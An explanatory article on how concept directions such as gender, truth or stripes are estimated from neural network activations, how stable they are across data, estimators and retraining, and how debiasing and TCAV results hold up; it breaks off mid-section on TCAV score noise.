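# Concept directions in the activation space of neural networks, and how stable they are

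## How a concept becomes a direction

A concept direction is a vector that represents a concept, such as gender, truth or fear, in a neural network's activation space. Researchers compute it from the network's activations, use it to detect the concept in new inputs, and often add it to the activations to change the network's output. The vector for the same concept can differ if researchers use other examples, another method or a retrained network. Anyone relying on such a vector needs to know how much it varies and whether that variation matters for their purpose.

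A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's list. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations. Each activation is a point in activation space, which has one dimension per number. Because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, the word "bank" has different activations after a sentence about rivers and after a sentence about loans. Image classifiers also have layers and activations, but take pictures as input instead of tokens.

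Researchers have to choose how to represent a whole text as a single activation. By default, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) uses the activation at the last token of a prompt that asks the model about the concept. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) averages the activations over all tokens after the first 50 in a short story.

### The linear representation hypothesis

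According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode human-interpretable concepts as directions in activation space. If so, researchers can use a concept's direction v to read the concept from an activation h or to steer the model. Reading means projecting h onto v with the dot product h·v, where a larger result means more of the concept. A simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations is called a probe. Steering means replacing h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength and v is called the steering vector.

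The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines it, is that some features are approximately linear, while the strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. Success with any one concept supports only the weak version.

Reading and steering also rest on different assumptions, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, pulled apart. Suppose an activation is a sum of features,

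h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the amount of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. To read feature i, a probe vector bᵢ must satisfy bᵢ·h ≈ zᵢ. This works if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and bᵢ is nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features. Nothing in that condition makes bᵢ equal to aᵢ. Garg and colleagues constructed cases in which a feature's two vectors are almost at right angles, and proved that they must nearly coincide if all the vectors have length close to 1. They also proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store and read them all. A network can therefore hold many more features than it has dimensions, at the price of small overlaps between them. The overlaps cause trouble for estimation: a direction computed from a limited set of examples may pick up other features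 that happen to occur alongside the target, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out.

### Three ways to compute the direction

The estimators start from a contrast set, which contains examples with the concept and examples without it. The choice of contrast partly determines the direction. Scherbakov and colleagues had language models write two million stories for 1,036 concepts. They treat a concept and its opposite as one unit because a label such as "honesty" doesn't define a direction until someone chooses what to contrast it with.

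The simplest estimator is the difference of means,

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation of the examples with the concept and μ₋ the average of those without. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that of all constant shifts this one brings the examples without the concept closest to their partners with it, by average squared distance. The proof amounts to the familiar fact that an average minimises squared error. It recommends the estimator for steering only if squared distance to a partner is the right thing to minimise.

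A linear probe has another aim, which is to tell the two classes apart. Logistic regression, a common choice, models the probability of the concept as

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The concept direction is w. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worked out where w ends up with unlimited data, if both classes have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together:

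w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

So the probe takes the difference of means and corrects it for the way activations vary within each class.

The third estimator is the first principal component of paired differences. For each pair of examples, compute

dᵢ = sᵢ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), with sᵢ = +1 or −1

and take the unit vector u that maximises the sum of (u·dᵢ)². In words, u is the line along which the differences spread most. Zou and colleagues first scaled every difference to a standard size and typically used between 5 and 128 pairs. Their version can do without labels until the last step, when someone has to decide which end of the line means more of the concept.

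The signs of the differences matter because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average before it measures spread. If every difference ran from "without" to "with", subtracting the average would also remove the shift common to all pairs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) avoids this by choosing each sign at random. Im and Li define the estimator without random signs, and their criticism of it partly depends on that choice. In an ideal contrast set, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, their version has no spread to measure, whereas the version with random signs recovers the vector exactly. The estimator can also fail on real data, whenever something other than the concept varies more from pair to pair.

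### Why the estimators disagree even with unlimited data

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Examples with the concept centre on (1, 0), examples without it centre on (−1, 0), and both classes have the covariance matrix [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the two tend to rise and fall together. The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). The inverse of the covariance matrix is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so the best linear classifier points along (1, −0.8). The angle between the two directions has a cosine of 1/√1.64, or 0.78, which makes it about 39 degrees. The calculation uses the exact means and covariances, so a larger sample would not reduce the angle.

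The table also includes the principal component of the unnormalized differences within pairs drawn independently from the two classes. The last column gives the share of examples that a cut-off at zero along each direction classifies correctly.

| Estimator | Direction | Angle from difference of means | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% |
| Best linear classifier | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 95% |
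| Principal component, random signs | (1, 0.35) | 19°, to the other side | 78% |
| Principal component, no random signs | (1, 1) | 45°, to the other side | 70% |

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it is useless on its own, but it helps the classifier because its noise is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cuts the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the distance between the class means at 2. The principal component leans the opposite way, towards the noise, because it maximizes total variance, including the variance that comes from noise.

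Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe two sensors, one recording a brain signal plus a heartbeat and the other only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to remove the heartbeat, so it gives equally strong weight to a sensor that receives no brain signal. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of brain function could operate in the wrong place.

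In the two-number example, reading and steering require different vectors. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), to every example without the concept reproduces the other class exactly. Moving those examples along the classifier's direction until their first coordinate also increases by 2 puts their centre at (1, −1.6), where few examples of either class lie. The difference of means corresponds to a representation vector, and the classifier's weights correspond to a probe vector.

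Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same split in image classifiers. They added artificial concepts to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and defined a concept's "true direction" as the change in activations between paired pictures with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three datasets, the difference of means lay closer to this direction, while the classifier's weights separated the classes better. But the true direction, as they defined it, is close to what a difference of means estimates, so the result confirms how the two vectors differ without establishing which one should be called the concept's direction.

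In language models, how much the estimators differ depends on the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between logistic-regression and difference-of-means directions of 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the cosines are 0.94 and 0.80. A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of 37 degrees, about as wide as in the example above. The two directions can also agree closely because of how the probe is trained. When a probe is fitted from zero weights, the first step is roughly along the difference of means, as Im and Li show, so stopping early leaves few steps in which the probe's direction can change.

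### How to read a cosine

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Its square is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.5 means a quarter, and an angle of 60 degrees. (All this assumes the ordinary dot product; another inner product would give other angles.)

In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a 99.9% range of ±0.036 from a simulation with 8,129 dimensions. Compared with random vectors, even a cosine of 0.1 looks like strong evidence of a relationship.

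The yardstick assumes vectors that are equally likely to point anywhere, and activations are far from that. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that in two layers of XLNet, an older language model, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the expected cosine between randomly chosen tokens. Dimensions like this one have averages far from zero, and a difference of means cancels any offset that both classes share. Uneven spread does not cancel. One measure of it, used in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), is the participation ratio,

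PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

where the λs are the variances along the principal axes of the activations. It equals d if the activations vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they vary along a single line. For random vectors with the same uneven spread as the activations, the typical size of a cosine is roughly 1/√PR. With a participation ratio of 50, say, chance alone would give about 0.14, nine times the textbook figure. A fairer baseline is to shuffle the labels of the contrast set, compute the direction again, and see what cosines come out.

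A direction can be unstable even when the cosine between two estimates of it is far above chance. Scherbakov and colleagues computed each direction twice, from separate sets of stories. With 8 stories on each side of the contrast, the median cosine between the two versions was only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. That is at least 25 times the textbook chance level, but less than a quarter of each vector's squared length lies along the other. The same vectors still separated new stories well, with a median AUROC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) of 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 stories, the cosines rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

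Sampling noise alone accounts for that rise. If S is the squared length of the true difference and N/n is the squared length of the noise left after averaging n stories, two independent estimates should have a cosine of about S / (S + N/n). Using sixteen times as many stories divides the noise term by sixteen, which raises a cosine of 0.39 to 0.91 and one of 0.47 to 0.93. Classification becomes accurate before the direction becomes stable because the noisy part of the vector adds about the same scatter to both classes, while the part along the true difference still separates their scores.

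### What can change, and what counts as a test

Two analyses of the same concept can differ in any of the following:

- the sampled examples, when someone draws a fresh set from the same source;
- the dataset or its wording, which made little difference when Scherbakov and colleagues fed the same stories to Qwen3-8B in five prompt formats (average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97);
- the estimator;
- the layer, of which Qwen3-8B offers 36 and gemma-2-9b 42;
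- the context, meaning the text or conversation that comes before the point where the researcher reads the activation;
- the training seed, the random number behind the starting weights, whether of the network itself or of a dictionary of directions that a second network learns from its activations.

Four kinds of test provide evidence that a direction means what its name suggests. Prediction on new data checks whether projections on the direction still pick out the concept in examples that weren't used to compute it, though a feature that merely accompanies the concept can also pass this test. Intervention checks whether the direction affects the output. Zou and colleagues distinguish stimulating or suppressing the direction, removing it to see whether it is necessary, and restoring it to see whether it is sufficient. Comparison with random or rival directions guards against attributing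 an effect to a particular direction when any change of the same size would produce it. In Qwen3-8B, steering against directions for harmful behaviour cut a score of jailbreak success from 0.527 to 0.079, but Scherbakov and colleagues found that random directions alone cut it to 0.377. Repetition means computing the direction again with one item on the list changed and measuring how closely the result matches the original.

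## Gender in word embeddings

Researchers computed gender directions in word embeddings years before today's language models existed. Word embeddings assign one vector to each word in a vocabulary. These vectors are static, so "bank" has the same one in every sentence. Findings about them may not hold for a language model's activations, which depend on context.

The best-known embeddings come from word2vec, a method published in 2013. A small network learns to predict which words appear near each other, and some of its weights become the word vectors, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Much of the research on gender used one set of these vectors, made from Google News text, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases.

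### The analogy test

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that simple arithmetic on word vectors could complete analogies. For "man is to woman as king is to …", the method computes

t = king − man + woman

and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with t, which is "queen". It also worked for many capitals, plurals and verb forms. The natural reading was that each relation has its own offset, roughly the same for every pair of words. The offset woman − man would then be a gender direction.

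But the usual procedure excludes the three input words as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction for a standard set of problems in 14 categories. The word closest to t was then the word in king's position in 93% of cases and the word in woman's position in another 5%.

Suppose again that vectors had only two numbers, and that king − man + woman came to (5, −1).

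| Word | Vector | Angle from (5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) | 22.6° |
| queen | (3, −2.5) | 28.5° |
| woman | (1, −1) | 33.7° |
| man | (1, 1) | 56.3° |

Queen wins only because the rules exclude king. (With four words the ban leaves no other candidate. In a real vocabulary queen still has to beat many thousands of words.)

Linzen also tried ignoring the offset and returning the nearest neighbour of the word in king's position, which solved 70% of the plural problems. Reversing the offset still solved 45%. Success on plurals therefore comes mostly from pairs like "banana" and "bananas" having similar vectors. Across all categories, however, using the offset raised accuracy from 24% to 60%.

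In the two-number example, t stops short of queen because woman − man is only half as long as queen − king. Real offsets fail for another reason. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that they have similar lengths but point in different directions. For vectors of length 1, the right answer beats the starting word only if

(woman − man) · (queen − king) > 1 − king · queen

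The right-hand side is half the squared length of queen − king. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition holds exactly when the cosine between them is above 0.5. Fournier and colleagues measured the cosines for 40 relations in the Google News vectors. The cosines averaged 0.30 for inflections such as plurals, 0.20 for facts such as capitals, 0.16 for derived words and 0.03 for relations such as synonyms. These offsets are too dissimilar for the arithmetic to work, and accuracy on inflections fell from 69% to 10% once the input words were allowed as answers.

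To test whether the offsets still had something in common, Fournier and colleagues compared true pairs, such as France–Paris, with scrambled ones, such as France–Ottawa. They computed an AUROC for how reliably two true offsets are more alike than two scrambled ones. It was 0.85 for inflections, 0.68 for derived words and 0.56 for facts, where 0.5 is chance. The regularity exists but is weak for facts, where scrambling the pairs lowered the average cosine between offsets only from 0.20 to 0.17. Countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. An offset can therefore separate two groups of words without leading from each word to its partner. The static input vectors of BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, also scored higher on inflections than on facts.

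### From ten word pairs to a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, turned the offset into a measuring instrument. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Take 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases from the Google News vectors, and scale each vector to length 1.
2. Choose ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she–he, woman–man and Mary–John.
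3. Subtract each pair's midpoint from both of its words. This leaves two vectors of opposite sign, each half the difference between the words.
4. Take the first principal component of all these vectors as the gender direction g. Every difference occurs with both signs, so the shift that the pairs share survives.
5. Project other words, such as the names of professions, onto g. Over 327 occupations, the average size of the cosine with g was 0.08.

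The first principal component accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences, while random vectors had no such dominant component. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, later found an average cosine of 0.5 between the ten differences. For differences between randomly chosen words, the cosines averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.09, about one and a half times that expected for random directions in 300 dimensions. Gender is therefore an unusually consistent relation for an embedding, though a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the directions still vary considerably between pairs. The dominant component adds little to this evidence, since ten equally long vectors with an average cosine of 0.5 must have at least half their total squared length along one line.

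To test whether the pairs capture gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", or by stereotype, such as "sewing". They kept the 50 most frequent male and 50 most frequent female suggestions of each kind. They then used each pair to classify these words. For example, the pair "she" and "he" classifies a word as female if it is closer to "she" than to "he". Accuracy across the ten pairs ranged from 75% to 93% on the definitional words and from 75% to 91% on the stereotyped ones.

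Crowd workers also rated how stereotyped each occupation was. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' projections on the single pair she − he, not on the ten-pair component. The she − he projections in the Google News vectors had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those in a separate embedding, built from web pages with another algorithm, so the ordering of occupations is not specific to one set of vectors.

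The analogy in the paper's title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, so the offset between them is short and the answer tends to be close to the third word in the analogy. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" have a cosine of 0.50. The same method completes "man is to apple as woman is to …" with "apples". Zhang and colleagues ran it on 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, and it returned the other word in the pair for 22% of all pairs and 76% of the plural pairs. Closeness explains why the answer is a neighbour of "computer programmer", but doesn't by itself explain why that neighbour is "homemaker".

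### Changing the words

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no strong reason for choosing these ten pairs over others. Zhang and colleagues kept the Google News vectors fixed and varied the words instead. They scored 320 professions with four published measures of bias, using one pair at a time. Two of the measures are identical for a single pair:

cos(w, she) − cos(w, he)

The third measure projects the word's vector onto the difference between the pair, scaled to length 1. The last is the share of the word's 100 nearest neighbours that lean female minus the share that lean male.

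Changing the word pair often changed whether a profession was labelled male or female. Only about a quarter of the professions kept the same label with all ten pairs on the projection measures, and fewer than 15% did on the neighbour measure. One projection measure labelled "surgeon" male with she–he and female with woman–man. Zhang and colleagues summarised the agreement with kappa, which is 1 if the labels always match and 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.45 and 0.42 for the projection measures and 0.29 for the neighbour measure.

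Changing a word's form had similar effects. With the pair she–he, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. Kappa averaged 0.46 to 0.56 between professions and their plurals, depending on the measure, and only 0.29 to 0.40 between professions and their upper-case forms.

The table shows the crowd test alongside two of the later checks. The fourth column shows how each pair compares with its capitalised version, such as She–He, on the 320 professions. The last column shows how each pair's results compare with a 1974 psychological inventory that lists "assertive" as a desirable trait for men and "compassionate" as one for women. The first two columns of results come from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and the others come from Zhang and colleagues, who used the cosine difference above.

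| Pair | Definitional words correct | Stereotyped words correct | Kappa with capitalised pair | Kappa with trait list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| her–his | 84% | 87% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
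| gal–guy | 85% | 85% | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| female–male | 84% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.01 |

The daughter–son direction did best of all on the crowd's stereotyped words, but its kappa of 0.03 on the trait list means about 52% correct when the two classes are equally large, which is barely better than chance. The crowd had supplied the words that came to mind first, such as "football", and a direction that sorts those correctly may still fail on words more weakly associated with gender.

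Part of the disagreement comes from using zero as the cut-off. A profession with a score near zero changes sides after a tiny shift, and zero is not a natural midpoint, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even "male" falls on the female side of their direction. But changing the pair also moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation in 66% to 71% of cases, with the standard deviation measured over about 48,000 common words.

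Other researchers had meanwhile been reusing and extending such lists. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 of them from 18 highly cited papers, seven of which had taken lists from earlier research on bias. They then measured how close six lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words, in embeddings trained on two kinds of book review. The six lists gave consistent results for reviews of romance novels but very different ones for reviews of history and biography, so whether a scholar found a gap between the genres would depend on the list. One of the six lists was itself stereotyped, consisting of occupations such as "nanny" and "socialite".

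Antoniak and Mimno also tested whether it matters how the female and male words are paired. They trained embeddings on 20 resampled versions of a collection of *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016. With the original pairs, one component dominated, and the words at its ends were mostly gendered. The male end also included "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher, so the direction reflected sports coverage as well as gender. With the same words in shuffled pairs, no component dominated, and words such as "mother", "father" and "son" appeared together at one end. With random pairs, variance declined gradually from one component to the next, and no gendered words appeared at the ends.

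Shuffling the pairs can't affect a difference of means, because the average female vector and the average male vector stay the same. It degrades the direction found by principal component analysis because a pair such as she–father differs in grammar as well as gender, and the first component is the direction of greatest variation. A large share of explained variance doesn't show that a direction has the intended meaning. For word lists about social class, the first component from shuffled pairs explained more variance than the one from the intended pairs.

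*[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt these experiments without the original code and got largely the same results, including the loss of the gender split after shuffling. Antoniak and Mimno had found in Wikipedia text that the first component explains less variance when the two word lists are more alike. The reproduction confirmed this for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but in the two sets of book reviews the relationship was almost absent or slightly reversed.

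### Training the vectors again

One test of stability keeps the words fixed and retrains the vectors. Two training runs can produce the same geometry in different coordinates, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product the same. Researchers therefore can't compare the coordinates directly, but they can compare each word's neighbours. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) defines stability as the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in two embeddings.

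By that standard, embeddings vary a good deal. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) credits Hellrich and Hahn with first pointing out that neighbours change substantially when only the random seed differs. Embeddings can vary even when the seed is fixed. *Analyzing Hypersensitive AI* (Regneri, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) reports five runs of word2vec on identical data from an online shop, with products in place of words. On average, two runs shared only 75% of a product's five nearest neighbours, because 30 parallel processes updated the same weights in an unpredictable order.

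Small changes in an embedding's training data can affect the predictions of models that use it. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, found that adding 1% more training text could change 15% of a sentiment classifier's predictions. Doubling the memory used for each word reduced the share of predictions that changed by 5% to 37% in relative terms.

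Gender scores vary less between training runs than nearest neighbours do. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 embeddings with different seeds for each combination of three text collections and two algorithms, then scored words with 23 gender pairs. For each word, they computed an intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from the choice of pair and not from the training run. This was above 0.6 for most words, so the choice of pair usually affected the score more than the training run did. Scores for rare words were less reliable. In one set of embeddings, correlations below 0.5 were about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among 10,000 frequent words.

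Du and colleagues also found that the 23 pairs were acceptably consistent with each other, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The two groups measured different things. Zhang and colleagues asked whether single pairs give the same verdict. Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which describes the reliability of the average over all pairs:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of pairs and r is the average correlation between them, assuming all pairs have equal variance. With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough to reach the conventional threshold of 0.7. The average can therefore be fairly dependable even when single pairs often disagree, which is a good reason to use many pairs.

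Changing the number of dimensions affects the size of the bias scores more than their order. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings of several sizes on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles. The ranking of professions was stable from 128 dimensions upwards, but the average bias kept shrinking as dimensions were added. Chance alone would produce such a decline, because the average size of the cosine between random vectors in d dimensions is about 0.8/√d, or 0.16 with 25 dimensions and 0.05 with 300. It therefore makes little sense to compare average bias between embeddings of different sizes. The 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported for occupations, in 300 dimensions, is less than twice the chance figure.

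Mirzaev and colleagues then resampled the word lists while keeping the embeddings fixed. An apparent difference in bias between Reddit's politics and pictures forums could easily have come from the choice of words (p > 0.5), but the programming forum's higher score was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

### Removing the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender stereotypes as well as measure them. For every word that should be neutral, they subtracted its component along g,

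w′ = w − (w·g)g

and scaled the result back to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as grandmother–grandfather so that each neutral word was equally close to both members. Crowd workers had judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped. Afterwards the figure was 6%, and scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender information remained after the removal. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original projection on the gender direction, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm then divided the altered vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original lean of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000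 words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. The classifier still reached 96.5% on an embedding that Zhao and colleagues had trained to confine gender to a single coordinate, even with that coordinate removed.

The clustering result shows that much of the information was still available along other straight directions, because k-means separates two groups with a flat boundary. The classifier's result alone would not show this, because the classifier could draw curved boundaries and might have relied on some obscure pattern.

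Removing the gender direction g changes the word vectors very little. A word whose cosine with g is 0.08 loses about 0.6% of its squared length, and its distances to most other words stay almost the same. "Nurse" ends up equally close to "he" and "she" but remains near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Among the professions, the number of male-leaning neighbours still had a correlation of 0.61 with the original bias, compared with 0.75 before the removal. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the direction is a good indicator of a word's gender association but does not determine it. A program that screens résumés could therefore still learn to favour men from the remaining associations between stereotyped words, even if all of those words had zero projection onto g. The same distinction between indicating and determining matters for attempts to erase truth from a language model.

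## Stripes in an image classifier

Bolukbasi and colleagues had only ten word pairs for their gender direction, but researchers who study image classifiers have more examples to work with. They compare photographs that show a concept with a random sample of other photographs, and can draw a new sample as often as they like to see how much the direction changes.

The best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It estimates whether a network's output for a class depends on a concept, for example whether the "zebra" output depends on stripes:

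1. Collect photographs of striped things and a random set of photographs.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept activation vector v is at right angles to that surface and points to the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the "zebra" output rises as the activation moves along v.
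5. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photographs for which the output rises.
6. Repeat with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

The rate in step 4 is the directional derivative

S = ∇z(h) · v

where z(h) is the "zebra" output as a function of the activation h, and the gradient ∇z(h) lists how fast that output rises with each number in h. S differs from photograph to photograph, just as the effect of a steering vector differs between inputs. The score uses only its sign, so a photograph with S = 0.001 counts as much as one with S = 5.

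Kim and colleagues tested the method on networks where they could check how much each one relied on a concept. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote the name of the class at the bottom, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, this accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose with the share of wrong captions. By contrast, 50 people who looked at heat maps of the important pixels identified the more important concept only 52% of the time (guessing gives 50%).

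The repeated runs matter because even a meaningless vector can get an extreme score. If the gradient is nearly the same for every zebra photograph, the derivative along almost any vector has the same sign for most of them, and the score is near 0 or 1. In one layer, vectors for "dotted" had high scores for zebras, but the t-test eliminated them.

But a concept can pass the t-test even if it hardly matters. For example, an average score of 0.52 over 500 runs is highly significant if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Every run also reuses the same striped photographs, so if most of them happen to show clothes, a consistent score may reflect clothes rather than stripes. Kim and colleagues saw this kind of association when they ranked pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO" and the top three were pinstripes.

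### Redrawing the random photographs

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much the vector changes between runs. Labelled examples of a concept are scarce, with about 50 per concept in a widely used collection, while random photographs are nearly unlimited. They therefore kept the n concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow. If β_N is the weight vector from logistic regression with a penalty on long vectors, their theorem states that

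√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

For large N, the vectors from different runs form a bell-shaped cloud around a fixed limit β_∞, and the variance of the cloud shrinks as 1/N. Ten times as many random photographs cut the variance to a tenth. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The random activations surround the average concept activation, so some of them lie beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant term α falls at a steady rate as random examples pile up, so that N·e^α approaches a finite limit.
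- The vector itself approaches a single limit.
- Very large activations are rare, as they are if activations are bounded or Gaussian.

The third assumption matters most. It presupposes that the vector settles, so the theorem establishes only how fast it settles and in what shape.

Rearranging the equations in their proof also shows where the vector settles:

β_∞ = (n/λ)(x̄ − z̃)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, x̄ is the average activation of the concept examples, and z̃ is an average of the random examples' activations, weighted toward the examples most like the concept. The limit is therefore a kind of difference of means. A very strong penalty makes the weights nearly equal, which brings the limit close to the ordinary difference of means. The limit is specific to one set of striped photographs and one source of random ones. Adding random photographs brings the vector closer to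 this limit, whether or not the limit is a good direction for stripes.

The ordinary difference of means needs no limit theorem, because the formula that accounted for the cosines of Scherbakov and colleagues also applies here. Let s be the squared length of the true difference between the average of the fixed concept set and the average of all possible random photographs, and let t be the total variance of the random activations, summed over all their numbers. With N random photographs, the noise has an average squared length of t/N, so the cosine between the vectors from two runs is roughly

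s / (s + t/N)

With s = 1 and t = 100, this gives 0.33 for 50 random photographs, 0.83 for 500 and 0.98 for 5,000.

A high cosine between such runs can be misleading because both use the same concept set. Suppose a second researcher collects another 50 striped photographs. Assume that striped photographs vary as much as random ones, and that the squared distance between the true averages of the two kinds is 1. Each researcher's striped average is then off by a squared distance of about 100/50 = 2. Even with unlimited random photographs, the two researchers' vectors have a cosine of only 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, though each researcher finds near-perfect agreement when repeating the analysis with the same striped photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that larger concept sets made the vectors more stable.

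Their main experiments covered four kinds of data:

- **Images:** the concepts were striped, zigzagged and dotted, mostly in the classifier ResNet-50.
- **Tables:** a small network predicted from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts.
- **Text:** the concepts were positive, negative and neutral adjectives, in a film-review classifier built on BERT and in the small language model SmolLM2.
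- **Images with text:** the models were CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, and the output was how well zebra pictures match the phrase "a photo of a zebra".

For each N between 10 and 300, the researchers computed 50 vectors and measured their total variance, then repeated this ten times. They report that the variance fell roughly as 1/N for every kind of data and every estimator. Their fitted curves are less uniform, each with the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that remains however many random examples are used. The table shows what the curves imply for one layer of ResNet-50 when N rises from 10 to 300. An exact 1/N law would cut the variance to a thirtieth. Hinge loss, the default in the original TCAV software, penalises only examples on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it.

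| Estimator | Vector variance divided by | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 10 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 21 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Hinge loss | 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The difference of means comes close to following the 1/N law. The vector found with hinge loss has hardly stabilized, possibly because the classifier is trained on the examples in a random order.

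### Scores that stay noisy

In Wenkmann and Garreau's results, the TCAV score can, surprisingly, stay noisy even as the vector v stabilizes. Each derivative S is a dot product with v, so its variance also falls as 1/N. But the score depends only on the signs of these derivatives, and when a photograph's derivative is almost zero, a tiny change in v can change its sign.

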